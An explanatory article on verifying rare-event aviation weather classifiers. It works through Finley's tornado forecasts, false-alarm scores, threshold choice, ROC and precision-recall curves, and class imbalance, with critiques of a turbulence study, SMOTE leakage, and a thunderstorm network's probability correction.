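# Judging Classifiers That Warn of Rare Aviation Weather: False Alarms, Missed Events and Class Imbalance

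## How warnings of rare weather are counted right or wrong

A hazard classifier is a model that outputs, for a given place and time, either a warning of dangerous weather or no warning. In aviation, the hazards include thunderstorms, severe turbulence, wind shear and fog, and most places are free of them most of the time. Meteorologists judge the classifier by verification, which means comparing each warning or absence of a warning with the weather that followed and counting how many were right and wrong. The method is older than machine learning and works the same way for a neural network, a fixed rule in radar software or a human forecaster.

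The classifier's inputs are observations and forecasts. *Safety of Flight*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) manual for pilots, lists the raw observations as surface and airborne readings, radar, lightning, satellite imagery and profilers, which measure conditions at successive heights above the ground. Many classifiers also use the output of numerical weather models, which forecast the coming hours from physical equations. The classifier usually produces a number, either a probability of the event or a score with no fixed meaning. To turn that number into a yes or no, someone must decide how high it has to be before a warning goes out.

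Thunderstorms bring lightning, hail and violent vertical currents. Clear-air turbulence is rough air away from storm clouds, normally above 15,000 feet. When severe, it can throw occupants against their belts and leave the aircraft briefly out of control. Wind shear is a sudden change in wind speed or direction. It is most dangerous close to the ground, where a crew has little height to recover. A microburst is a small, intense downdraught that spreads out when it hits the surface. An aircraft crossing it meets a headwind, then sinking air, then a tailwind, within two or three miles. Fog is cloud at ground level, which can cut visibility below what a landing requires.

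### Who acts on a warning

An airline's dispatcher, who plans and oversees flights from the ground, often has to act on a forecast hours before a flight reaches the weather. Under the US rules in the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, a scheduled domestic flight cannot normally start until a dispatcher authorises it. The dispatcher must know the reported and forecast weather along the route and must tell the captain about clear-air turbulence, thunderstorms and low-altitude wind shear, both before departure and in flight as new information arrives. A warning may lead the dispatcher to change the route, delay the flight or name a backup airport, called an alternate. A forecast of fog can be enough to require an alternate, because domestic flights under instrument rules need at least one unless the destination forecast shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility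 of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after.

The FAA's *Weather Information*, part of its standing orders to air traffic controllers, requires them to advise pilots of hazardous weather that may affect operations within 150 nautical miles of their sector. Controllers also collect pilot reports and relay them to other aircraft, and when a pilot asks for a route around the weather, they approve one or suggest another. For wind shear alerts, they only have to read out the text on the tower display. In one FAA example, the controller warns the crew of a microburst on the approach and tells them to expect a 35-knot loss of airspeed about two miles from the runway. If the crew continues the approach, they should be ready to fly the escape procedure.

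Some aircraft carry their own wind shear detector, which typically monitors the air about three miles ahead. *Avoidance of WindShear by PWS* (2016), from Japan's air traffic control association (ATCAJ), quotes the FAA's glossary on how crews may respond to an alert. A crew on the take-off roll may abandon the take-off, and a crew on approach may go around or fly an escape manoeuvre. The crew either takes such action or continues, so even a classifier that grades the danger finely ends up giving them a yes or a no.

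### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard example of counting yes-or-no warnings is a tornado forecasting experiment that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran in the spring of 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs it in detail. Twice a day, Finley used the latest surface weather map to judge whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favourable for tornadoes. Most forecasts covered eight hours, but the morning forecasts in May covered sixteen. A "favourable" forecast counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during that period.

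Each district in each period is one case, and there were 2,803 of them. Every case falls into one of four boxes:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecast: tornado** | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| **Forecast: no tornado** | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley published the percentage of his forecasts that were correct. Hits and correct negatives totalled 2,708, or 96.6% of all cases. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right in all 2,752 cases without one, or 98.2% of the total. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, cite a letter to *Science* from that August whose writer made the same complaint and estimated that an "ignoramus" could score 95%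 this way.

Accuracy is misleading here because the base rate, the fraction of all cases in which the event happens, is so low. It is 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%, so correct negatives make up most of the score. Accuracy is less misleading for more common weather. A verification guide by the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which works under the World Meteorological Organization, gives an invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts in which it rains on 105 of 365 days. The forecasts are right 83% of the time, better than the 71% that never forecasting rain would achieve.

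A base rate depends partly on the area and time window that count as one case. If each of Finley's districts were divided into quarters, most of the new, smaller cases would contain no tornado, so the base rate would fall although the weather had not changed. If the whole region over the whole spring counted as one case, the base rate would be 100%. Any figure for a hazard's rarity therefore needs to come with an area and a time window.

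Finley had real forecasting ability despite Gilbert's point, but the percentage correct did not show it. Someone making 100 tornado forecasts at random among the 2,803 cases could expect 100 × 51/2,803 hits, a little under two. Finley had 28, about 15 times as many, as Ebert and Milne note.

### Scores from the four boxes

Other measures use the same four counts and leave out, or hold apart, the mass of correct negatives. Five of them recur throughout the study of aviation warnings:

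| Measure | Formula | Finley's result | Also known as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection (POD) | hits / (hits + misses) | 28/51 = 0.55 | recall, hit rate |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | false alarms / (hits + false alarms) | 72/100 = 0.72 | one minus precision |
| False positive rate | false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives) | 72/2,752 = 0.026 | probability of false detection |
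| Critical success index (CSI) | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 28/123 = 0.23 | threat score |
| Peirce skill score | POD − false positive rate | 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52 | true skill statistic, Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant |

So Finley caught slightly more than half of the tornado cases, and nearly three in four of his tornado forecasts were false alarms. Precision, the more common term in machine learning, is the share of warnings that prove right, which is 0.28 here. POD is the share of events that had a warning. Precision and the FAR are shares of the warnings issued, so they are the measures that apply to a pilot who has just received one.

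The critical success index (CSI) is roughly accuracy with the correct negatives left out. Gilbert proposed it in 1884 as the "ratio of verification" and immediately recognized that its value depends on how common the event is.

The Peirce skill score takes more explaining. The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce published it in November of the same year. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made some fraction *i* of the forecasts, and that someone guessing at random made the rest. Suppose the guesser says "tornado" with probability *q*. Then the mixture has

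POD = *i* + (1 − *i*)*q*

false positive rate = (1 − *i*)*q*

Subtracting the second line from the first eliminates *q* and leaves *i*. Finley's 0.52 therefore means that his POD and false positive rate match those of a mixture of 52% perfect forecasts and 48% guesses. A forecaster who never warns scores 0 − 0 = 0, one who always warns scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect one scores 1. *Finley Tornados*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, points out that the score is close to the POD when the false positive rate is tiny, as it often is for rare events. Meteorologists have argued since 1884 over which of these scores suits rare events.

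A score is only as reliable as the counts used to calculate it, and Finley's counts may contain errors. He thought his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of his false alarms may have been unreported tornadoes, and some correct negatives may have been misses. Pooling the counts also hides differences between forecasts. The monthly figures in Murphy's paper give a FAR of 0.86 for March (37 false alarms in 43 warnings) and 0.20 for the eight-hour forecasts in May (2 in 10), but ten warnings are too few to support much of a conclusion about May. For this reason, the Joint Working Group advises putting error bounds on scores, especially for rare events, where even a long record may contain only a few cases.

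### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

The FAR and the false positive rate have the same numerator, and writers have called both the "false alarm rate". EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a training page for forecasters, defines both and uses "rate" only for the share of non-events that drew a warning. For Finley's forecasts, the FAR is 0.72 and the false positive rate is 0.026, so confusing them produces an error of a factor of about 27.

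Experts also confuse the false alarm rate with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) wrote that US tornado warnings in 2003 had a "false alarm rate" of 0.76, meaning that about three in four warnings were false. They corrected the term in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), where they also surveyed American Meteorological Society journals from 2001 to 2007. Of the 26 articles that used the terms, 10 departed from the accepted definitions, and Barnes and colleagues recommended printing the formula.

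A group of airlines, pilots, FAA staff and others set performance targets for wind shear and microburst alerts at US airports. A presentation by NCAR (2012), the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, gives them as a POD of "90% or better" and a "False Alarm Rate (FAR)" of "10% or better". The second target is ambiguous because FAR usually stands for the false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that are false, while "false alarm rate" usually means the share of quiet cases that receive a warning. In Finley's season, a POD of 90% would mean about 46 hits. Alongside those hits, a false alarm ratio of 10% would mean about 5 false alarms, while a false alarm rate of 10% would mean about 275.

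"Hit rate" is also ambiguous. It usually means POD, but Ebert and Milne list it as a name for accuracy as well. Glahn (2004) attributed the spread of "hit rate" and "false alarm rate" among meteorologists largely to the ROC curve, which plots one against the other.

### The decision threshold

Finley sorted each case straight into favourable or unfavourable. A classifier that produces a score needs one more step, the choice of a decision threshold: the score above which it issues a warning. Take ten invented hours at an airport, three of which turned out to have a thunderstorm, in order of the classifier's score:

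| Score | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

The classifier is decent but imperfect. One quiet hour scored 0.75, and one storm scored only 0.30. Each threshold turns these ten scores into a different two-by-two table:

| Warn above | Hits | Misses | False alarms | POD | False positive rate | Precision |
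|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.25 removes both misses and adds three false alarms, without any change to the model itself. A published POD therefore means little without the number of false alarms, and vice versa. According to EUMeTrain's page, a forecaster can lower the FAR by forecasting the event less often, at the risk of more misses, which the FAR does not count. Forecasters of rare and severe events tend to do the opposite and forecast them more often. Finley warned about twice as often as tornadoes occurred, and Ebert and Milne quote Murphy's explanation that people generally regard a miss as the worse error. The right threshold depends on how serious each error is for the person who receives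 the warning.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

Researchers can judge a classifier before choosing a threshold by trying every threshold and plotting the results. The ROC (receiver, or relative, operating characteristic) curve plots POD on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal. In the example, it starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no warnings go out. It then passes through (0, 0.33), (0.14, 0.67) and (0.43, 1.00) and ends at (1, 1), where every hour gets a warning. Random scores would on average give the diagonal between these two corners. A good classifier's curve climbs steeply at the left edge because, as the threshold falls, the classifier finds most of the events before it starts to flag quiet hours.

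The area under the curve, or AUC, condenses the graph to one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so it is easy to work out by counting pairs. Three storms and seven quiet hours give 21 pairs. The storm at 0.90 scores higher than all seven quiet hours, the storm at 0.60 scores higher than six, and the storm at 0.30 scores higher than four. The storm has the higher score in 17 of the 21 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81.

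The precision-recall curve plots precision against POD for the same thresholds. Here it runs through (0.33, 1.00), (0.67, 0.67) and (1.00, 0.50), then drops to (1.00, 0.30) when every hour gets a warning, because precision then equals the base rate. As the threshold is lowered, POD and the false positive rate never fall, but precision can rise or fall. At a threshold of 0.70 it is 0.50, with one hit and one false alarm, and at 0.50 it is back up to 0.67. Finley's forecasts have no scores to apply thresholds to, so they give a single point on each graph, (0.026, 0.55) on the plot of POD against false positive rate and (0.55, 0.28) on the precision-recall plot.

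The two curves respond differently to rarity. Suppose the airport had ten times as many quiet hours, with the same spread of scores, so that storms made up 3 cases in 73. False alarms and non-events would both grow tenfold, so the false positive rate at each threshold would stay the same, as would the ROC curve and its AUC of 0.81. At the threshold of 0.25, though, there would be 30 false alarms for the same three hits, and precision would drop from 0.50 to 0.09.

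## A clear-air turbulence classifier tested on equal numbers of events and non-events

In the invented airport example, adding quiet hours cut precision from 0.50 to 0.09 but did not change the ROC curve. The same arithmetic applies to a real turbulence classifier. Gökdeniz and Ülkü (2026), in *Predictive Modeling of High-Altitude Clear Air Turbulence in the United States*, trained models to distinguish pilots' reports of clear-air turbulence from reports of smooth air. Their best model detected 87% of the moderate-to-severe cases, and only 15% of its warnings were false. But about half of the test cases were turbulent, whereas turbulence of that strength probably occurs in only about 1% of hours at a typical point in busy airspace.

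### The data and the published scores

Gökdeniz and Ülkü collected pilot reports from 2022 to 2024 over the contiguous United States, at pressure levels from 350 to 200 hPa (roughly 27,000 to 39,000 feet). They found 19,213 reports of clear-air turbulence, from light to severe. They then selected the same number of reports of no turbulence, because they considered a balanced data set crucial for machine learning.

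The researchers described the air around each report using the ERA5 reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather from observations and a numerical model. ERA5 provides hourly values on a 0.25-degree grid, with points about 28 km apart from north to south. The researchers used its winds and temperatures to calculate turbulence diagnostics, which are formulas for conditions that tend to make air rough. These included vertical wind shear, the change of wind with height, and the Richardson number, which compares the stability of the air with that shear. The models also received latitude and longitude and, in half of the runs, aircraft properties such as wing loading and drag, because aircraft respond differently to the same air.

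Gökdeniz and Ülkü compared five algorithms. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs, while random forest, AdaBoost, LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees. XGBoost builds its trees one after another, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained the algorithms on a random 70% of the reports and tested them on the other 30%.

For moderate-to-severe turbulence, XGBoost with aircraft properties had a POD of 0.866, a FAR of 0.150, a CSI of 0.753, a Peirce skill score (TSS in the paper) of 0.716 and an AUC of 0.928. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.786 on the same task.

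### The same classifier at lower base rates

The paper does not list the false positive rate, but subtracting the Peirce skill score from the POD gives it: 0.866 − 0.716 = 0.150. The classifier therefore warned in 15% of the smooth cases. With this rate, the POD and a base rate π, anyone can work out the precision, using a formula that Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, give in their survey of methods for imbalanced data:

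precision = POD × π / (POD × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

The FAR is one minus this. The table applies the classifier's two rates to 100,000 cases at three base rates:

| Base rate | Events | Hits | False alarms | FAR | CSI | Peirce skill score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 43,300 | 7,500 | 0.148 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.928 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 866 | 14,850 | 0.945 | 0.055 | 0.716 | 0.928 |
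| 0.1% | 100 | 87 | 14,985 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.716 | 0.928 |

The first row matches the published CSI and almost matches the published FAR, which confirms that about half of the moderate-to-severe test cases were events. At a base rate of 1%, about one warning in 18 would be right, and at 0.1% about one in 174, so a dispatcher who rerouted flights on such warnings would nearly always do so unnecessarily.

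The Peirce skill score and the AUC stay the same when the base rate changes because they combine rates that each come from one class alone, whereas FAR and CSI mix the two classes. FARs from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both studies give their base rates. Gökdeniz and Ülkü list a Brazilian study with a FAR of 0.26, but readers cannot tell from that number alone whether the Brazilian classifier was worse than theirs.

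A high AUC is also less reassuring when events are rare, because it covers every threshold, including many that no forecaster could use. At a base rate of 1%, a false positive rate of 10% means 9,900 false alarms per 100,000 cases. Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 events, its FAR would be 0.91. Only the far left edge of the ROC curve, where false positive rates are low, matters in practice. The XGBoost model would need a false positive rate of about 0.9%, a seventeenth of its actual rate, to bring the FAR down to 0.5 with the same POD. The published scores do not show how many more events the model would miss at a threshold that strict.

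The base rates in the table are realistic. *Jet streams in a changing climate* (Williams, Prosser and Smith, 2025) estimates that an average point over the North Atlantic had 96.1 hours of moderate-or-greater clear-air turbulence in 2020, about 1.1% of the year, and 27.4 hours of severe-or-greater turbulence, or 0.3%. *Evidence for large increases in clear-air turbulence over the past four decades* (Prosser, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which diagnoses turbulence from reanalysis data, not aircraft encounters. The figures are therefore approximate, and the rate over the United States may differ.

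The base rate can also change which model looks better. Adding aircraft properties raised XGBoost's POD for moderate-to-severe turbulence from 0.845 to 0.866, which Gökdeniz and Ülkü present as a significant improvement in safety. It also raised the false positive rate from 0.137 to 0.150, and the AUC stayed at 0.928. In 100,000 cases, half of them events, the change adds 1,050 hits and 650 false alarms, which looks worthwhile. At a base rate of 1%, it adds 21 hits and about 1,300 false alarms. Adding the same properties to LightGBM lowered its POD from 0.878 to 0.857.

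### Smooth reports and ordinary air

The table assumes that the classifier would keep both its POD and its false positive rate in everyday use. This assumption is weaker for the false positive rate, because the non-events in the test were pilots' reports of smooth air, which are not a random sample of the atmosphere. The FAA tells its staff to ask pilots for reports where moderate or greater turbulence exists or where someone has reported or forecast it. If a pilot then meets none, the entry is "NEG". Many smooth reports may therefore come from air where turbulence seemed likely, and a classifier should produce more false alarms in such air than in ordinary calm air.

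If so, the FARs in the table are too high. But even if the actual false positive rate were ten times lower, at 1.5%, the FAR would still be 0.63 at a base rate of 1% and about 0.95 at 0.1%.

Light turbulence could push the error the other way. The moderate-to-severe test seems to have compared the stronger reports only with smooth ones, leaving out the light ones. In practice, a warning of moderate turbulence is a false alarm if the air turns out to be only slightly bumpy, and such air probably resembles the real events more than smooth air does. It is also common. Williams and colleagues reported 546.8 hours of light-or-greater turbulence in 2020, more than five times the figure for moderate-or-greater. Pilot reports have other biases, but because of these two alone, the real false positive rate could be higher or lower than the measured one.

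A test at the natural base rate avoids the problem, and one exists for the same weather data. Kaluza (2025), in *Climatology of upper‐tropospheric turbulence*, compared turbulence diagnostics from ERA5 with measurements of eddy dissipation rate (EDR), a measure of turbulence intensity that does not depend on the aircraft type. As the diagnostics' POD rose, their precision fell exponentially. Turbulence was more than five times as frequent near high clouds, but even there the diagnostics had to overpredict heavily to catch a worthwhile share of events. A learned combination of the diagnostics should do better than the diagnostics alone, which are what Kaluza tested, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

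### Why imbalance makes training harder

Gökdeniz and Ülkü had reason to balance their data, because a learning algorithm usually adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the training cases. If 1,000 of 100,000 cases are events, the other 99,000 dominate that average, and a model that gives every case a 1% probability of being an event already has a low error.

Such a model may still learn something useful. It might give risky air a probability of 10%, ten times the base rate. But by default, most software warns only when the probability exceeds 50%, so the classifier would issue no warnings and appear to have learned nothing. Lowering the threshold solves this without changing the data.

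A shortage of events is harder to fix. With only 50 severe cases, an algorithm cannot learn much about the variety of conditions that produce severe turbulence, whatever the ratio of events to non-events. Intharah and colleagues also list noisy examples and overlap between the classes as causes of problems that people often blame on imbalance.

Researchers commonly rebalance the training data in one of several ways. Undersampling drops non-events at random. In the example, keeping all 1,000 events and 1,000 non-events gives equal classes but discards 99% of the non-events, including many that could have helped the model identify harmless air. Random oversampling keeps all the original data and adds copies of the events, but the model may overfit the repeated cases.

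SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, makes new events in place of copies. Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, proposed it, and the standard version works as follows:

1. Take a real event and find its five nearest neighbours among the other real events, measuring distance in the space of the model's inputs.
2. Pick one of the five at random.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
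4. Create a new event that lies a fraction λ of the way from the first event to the second in every input.

Suppose one turbulent case has a wind speed of 40 m/s and a temperature of −50°C, and its chosen neighbour has 60 m/s and −46°C. With λ = 0.25, the synthetic event has 45 m/s and −49°C. Balancing the 100,000 cases would require 98,000 synthetic events, or 98 for each real event.

SMOTE assumes that conditions between two events would also produce an event, which may be false. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that SMOTE can create combinations of values that could not occur. In weather data, a point halfway between a case over the Rocky Mountains and one over the East Coast could be located in the Midwest, with weather values averaged from the two cases.

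Class weights change how much each error counts without changing the data. Giving each event a weight of 99 makes the 1,000 events count as much as the 99,000 non-events. This has nearly the same effect as copying each event 99 times, without enlarging the data set.

### Rebalancing for training and for testing

Whether rebalancing improves a model depends on the algorithm and the score. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of the pairings by G-mean, the square root of the product of POD and the share of non-events that correctly drew no warning. By AUC it did better in only 49.7%, and by the area under the precision-recall curve in 34.3%. G-mean depends on the threshold, and resampling makes a model warn more often at the usual threshold of 0.5, so much of the gain in G-mean comes from warning more often. With random forests and gradient boosting,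 the family that includes XGBoost, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on G-mean.

The strongest evidence for SMOTE comes from tests on weaker algorithms. Intharah and colleagues cite a benchmark by Kovács (2019) on 104 data sets, in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of a support vector machine from 0.857 to 0.900 and that of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark did not include class weights, a tuned threshold or a strong combination of trees. Rebalancing the training data is therefore reasonable to try, but it distorts the model's probabilities. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found that a correction after training could largely repair this distortion.

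Rebalancing the test data is much harder to defend than rebalancing the training data. A poor choice in training leads to poor scores on realistic test data, but a rebalanced test understates the share of warnings that would be false alarms in use. Gökdeniz and Ülkü balanced their reports before splitting them, so the training and test sets both had about as many events as non-events. They could have kept the balanced training set and tested on data with a realistic share of smooth cases. They could also have reported POD and the false positive rate and converted them to a FAR at a stated base rate.

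Testing classifiers on resampled data is common. Intharah and colleagues took a random sample of papers that apply resampling to practical problems in medicine, finance and other fields. Of the 110 applications whose full text they could examine, 46 had results calculated on resampled test data. Accuracy was reported for 92 of the 110, and the area under the precision-recall curve for two.

### Near-copies in the test set

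A test can also mislead when the training data in effect included some of the test cases. Machine learning researchers call this leakage, meaning that the model was trained on information it would not have in use. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a review by Kapoor and Narayanan documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields.

Applying SMOTE before splitting the data is one way to cause leakage between the training and test sets. Each synthetic event lies between two real ones. If the synthetic event lands in the training set and one of its parents in the test set, the model is tested on a case very close to one it was trained on. Synthetic events also enter the test set, where they lie close to real events in the training set.

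Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured how much applying SMOTE before the split can inflate the AUC. They generated 10,000 points with five random inputs each and labelled a random 10% of them as events, so the inputs could not predict the labels. The AUC was 0.49 without SMOTE and 0.48 with SMOTE applied after the split, both close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With SMOTE applied before the split, it was 0.95.

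Vandewiele and colleagues then rebuilt eleven published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. One study had reported an AUC of 0.99. They could match it only by oversampling before splitting the data. When they split the data before oversampling, which is the correct order, the AUC fell to 0.54.

Gökdeniz and Ülkü's random split could have put near-copies of test cases in the training set, even though they made no synthetic events and selecting fewer smooth reports creates no copies. Several aircraft may fly through the same rough air within an hour, and each may report it. Reports from the same grid box, level and hour have identical ERA5 values, and those from nearby boxes and hours have similar ones. If a test case has one near-copy, there is a 70% chance that the near-copy is in the training set. With two, the chance that at least one is there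 is 91%. Vandewiele and colleagues warn of the same fault in studies that cut one recording into segments and scatter them across both sets.

How much this raised the scores is unknown. The 38,426 reports average about 1.5 per hour for the whole country, so exact duplicates of the weather inputs may be uncommon. But turbulence reports cluster on rough days and busy routes, and one jet stream can affect a large region for many hours. Gökdeniz and Ülkü ran a fivefold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and found that XGBoost's scores hardly varied. Random folds would still put reports from similar times and places in both the training and test sets, so stable scores do not rule out leakage. Training on 2022 and 2023 and testing on 2024 would have been a better check, as would holding out whole weeks.

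### Latitude and longitude as predictors

Latitude and longitude were the most important inputs in both LightGBM and XGBoost. Longitude accounted for 17.5% of the total importance in LightGBM and 11% in XGBoost. TI3, a turbulence index based on wind shear and other features of the flow, came third with about 8% in each. Mountains and regional weather do affect turbulence, and Gökdeniz and Ülkü take the ranking as a sign of this.

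The coordinates may also carry information about reporting practices. Some busy areas may produce a higher ratio of turbulent to smooth reports because controllers ask more often or crews have different habits, and a classifier can learn that ratio as though it reflected the weather. The paper's map gives some reason to suspect this, because high values of TI3 overlap with turbulence reports across most of the country but not around New York, where reports cluster and traffic is heavy. Sharman, Wolff and colleagues (2002), in *Climatologies of Upper-Level Turbulence over the Continental U.S. and Oceans*, had to remove the effect of air traffic patterns from nearly two million pilot reports before they could map turbulence.

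Leakage could add to the coordinates' importance. Decision trees can divide the map into small areas, and a location combined with particular winds and temperatures can identify a single episode that appears in both the training and test sets. Retraining without coordinates and testing on a later year would help separate these explanations.

### Two other studies that used SMOTE

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Research on Dangerous Flight Weather Prediction based on Machine Learning*, proposed a support vector machine for predicting storms and turbulence, and used SMOTE because both are rare. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They used records from the US Storm Prediction Center and reported that their model scored higher than a random forest and a neural network on accuracy, AUC and F1, which is the harmonic mean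 of precision and POD.

The paper notes that accuracy can mislead when classes are unbalanced, but it gives no base rate or count of events. It also doesn't report how the data were split or whether SMOTE was applied before or after the split. Readers therefore can't calculate the FAR or tell whether leakage affected the AUC, so the comparison is weak evidence that the method works.

*Explainable Learning Framework for the Assessment and Prediction of Wind Shear-Induced Aviation Turbulence* (2025) handled the test set better by keeping the original proportions of events and non-events. It used 6,837 pilot reports of wind shear at Hong Kong International Airport from 2007 to 2023, of which 1,169 involved significant turbulence. The researchers set aside 30% of the reports for testing and applied SMOTE only to the rest, raising the number of events in training from 818 to 3,967. The test set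 had 351 events among 2,052 reports, or 17.1%.

They trained the same type of model, a sum of simple curves that people can inspect, with and without SMOTE:

| | Without SMOTE | With SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 52 | 266 |
| Misses | 299 | 85 |
| False alarms | 26 | about 575 |
| POD | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| FAR | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| CSI | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.566 | 0.710 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | 0.262 | 0.321 |
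| AUC | 0.788 | 0.785 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of POD and the share of non-events that drew no warning. The paper's text does not give the number of false alarms with SMOTE, but it can be calculated from the scores. A balanced accuracy of 0.710 and a POD of 0.758 mean that 66.2% of the 1,701 non-events drew no warning, so about 575 were false alarms. The MCC is the correlation between warnings and events, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

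SMOTE added 214 hits and about 550 false alarms, which may be worthwhile if misses have serious consequences. The AUC barely changed, so SMOTE did not improve how the model ranked the cases. Lowering the original model's threshold would probably have had much the same effect, but the study did not include that comparison.

The 17.1% base rate also covers only flights that had already reported wind shear. Among all arrivals and departures at the airport, about one in 3,500 (0.03%) has reported significant turbulence. The model cannot be applied to all those flights because its inputs include the strength and altitude of the wind shear that the pilot met. Its scores measure how well it separates known wind shear encounters with significant turbulence from those without it, not how well it can warn a crew before the encounter.

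## A thunderstorm network tested at the true frequency of storms

Gökdeniz and Ülkü balanced their turbulence reports for both training and testing. A team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) balanced only the training data when it built SALAMA, a neural network that estimates the probability of a thunderstorm from the output of a weather model. The test data kept the natural frequency of storms, about 2% of cases in a Central European summer, so the scores show how many false alarms to expect in use. A network trained on data in which half the cases are storms greatly overestimates their probability when storms are rare, so the team also needed a way to correct its estimates.

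### Weather-model inputs and lightning labels

*A machine-learning approach to thunderstorm forecasting through post-processing of simulation* (Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Gerz, 2023) described the first version of SALAMA. Its inputs come from ICON-D2-EPS, a model that the German weather service runs every three hours for Germany and its neighbours on a grid of about 2 km. The model simulates wind, temperature and moisture but not lightning, and none of its variables directly indicates a thunderstorm. SALAMA therefore combines 21 indirect signs at each grid point, including unstable air, cloud cover, humidity, ice content and simulated radar reflectivity, which is how strongly the simulated rain and hail would reflect a radar signal.

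The researchers left location, time of day and time of year out of SALAMA's inputs because they assumed that all thunderstorms share one signature. SALAMA therefore cannot use coordinates to learn where people tend to report bad weather, as the turbulence classifier may have done.

The storm observations come from LINET, a network of lightning sensors that detects more than 95% of strokes and locates them to within 150 m on average. A case is one grid point at one full hour. It counts as a thunderstorm if lightning struck less than 15 km away and less than 30 minutes before or after. By that definition, 2.1% of the test cases were thunderstorms. The sensors cover the whole region at all times, so a case without lightning is a fairly reliable non-event. The absence of a pilot report is less reliable evidence, because there may have been no aircraft in the area.

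When the researchers trained the network on data with storms at their natural frequency, it output "no storm" for every case. The usual threshold of 0.5 could explain part of this, but probably not all, since the version trained on balanced data assigned some storms a corrected probability above 0.5.

The researchers then dropped non-events at random until storms made up half of the 400,000 training cases, but left the 100,000 test cases unchanged. Balancing the training set may not have been essential. In the doctoral thesis *Identification of thunderstorm occurrence in convection-permitting ensemble forecasts using deep neural networks*, Vahid Yousefnia (2025) points to other teams that trained storm networks without balancing, and suggests that those teams could have used far smaller training sets with no loss of skill. If so, dropping non-events mainly saves computing time.

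### Correcting the probabilities

The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *x* stand for the inputs in one case and *g* for the base rate. The probability of a storm given those inputs is

P(storm | *x*) = *g* P(*x* | storm) / [*g* P(*x* | storm) + (1 − *g*) P(*x* | no storm)]

Write *R* for the ratio P(*x* | no storm) / P(*x* | storm), which measures how much more typical the inputs are of quiet weather than of storms. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *g* P(*x* | storm) gives

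*p* = 1 / (1 + *R*(1 − *g*)/*g*)

In the balanced training set *g* is one half, so the network learns to output *p′* = 1 / (1 + *R*). Rearranged, this is *R* = (1 − *p′*)/*p′*. Dropping non-events at random changes *g* but not *R*, so the same *R* applies at the natural base rate, and substituting it into the previous line gives

*p* = *g p′* / (*g p′* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p′*))

With *g* = 0.021, a raw output of 0.90 becomes 0.0189 / (0.0189 + 0.0979), or about 0.16. Other values change as follows:

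| Raw output *p′* | Corrected probability *p* |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.96 |

A raw output of 0.50 means that the inputs favour neither class, so the corrected probability is simply the base rate. The correction divides the odds of a storm by 979/21, or about 47, so odds of nine to one become roughly one to five.

The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so the ROC and precision-recall curves stay the same. A forecaster could get the same warnings from the raw output by using a higher threshold. The corrected number is still useful because users need a probability they can take literally when they weigh the consequences of acting against those of missing a storm.

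Machine learning researchers call this mismatch between training and use prior probability shift. Vahid Yousefnia traces the formula to work from 2001. The formula relies on the retained non-events being a random sample of all non-events, which is true for SALAMA but not for the smooth-air reports in the turbulence study.

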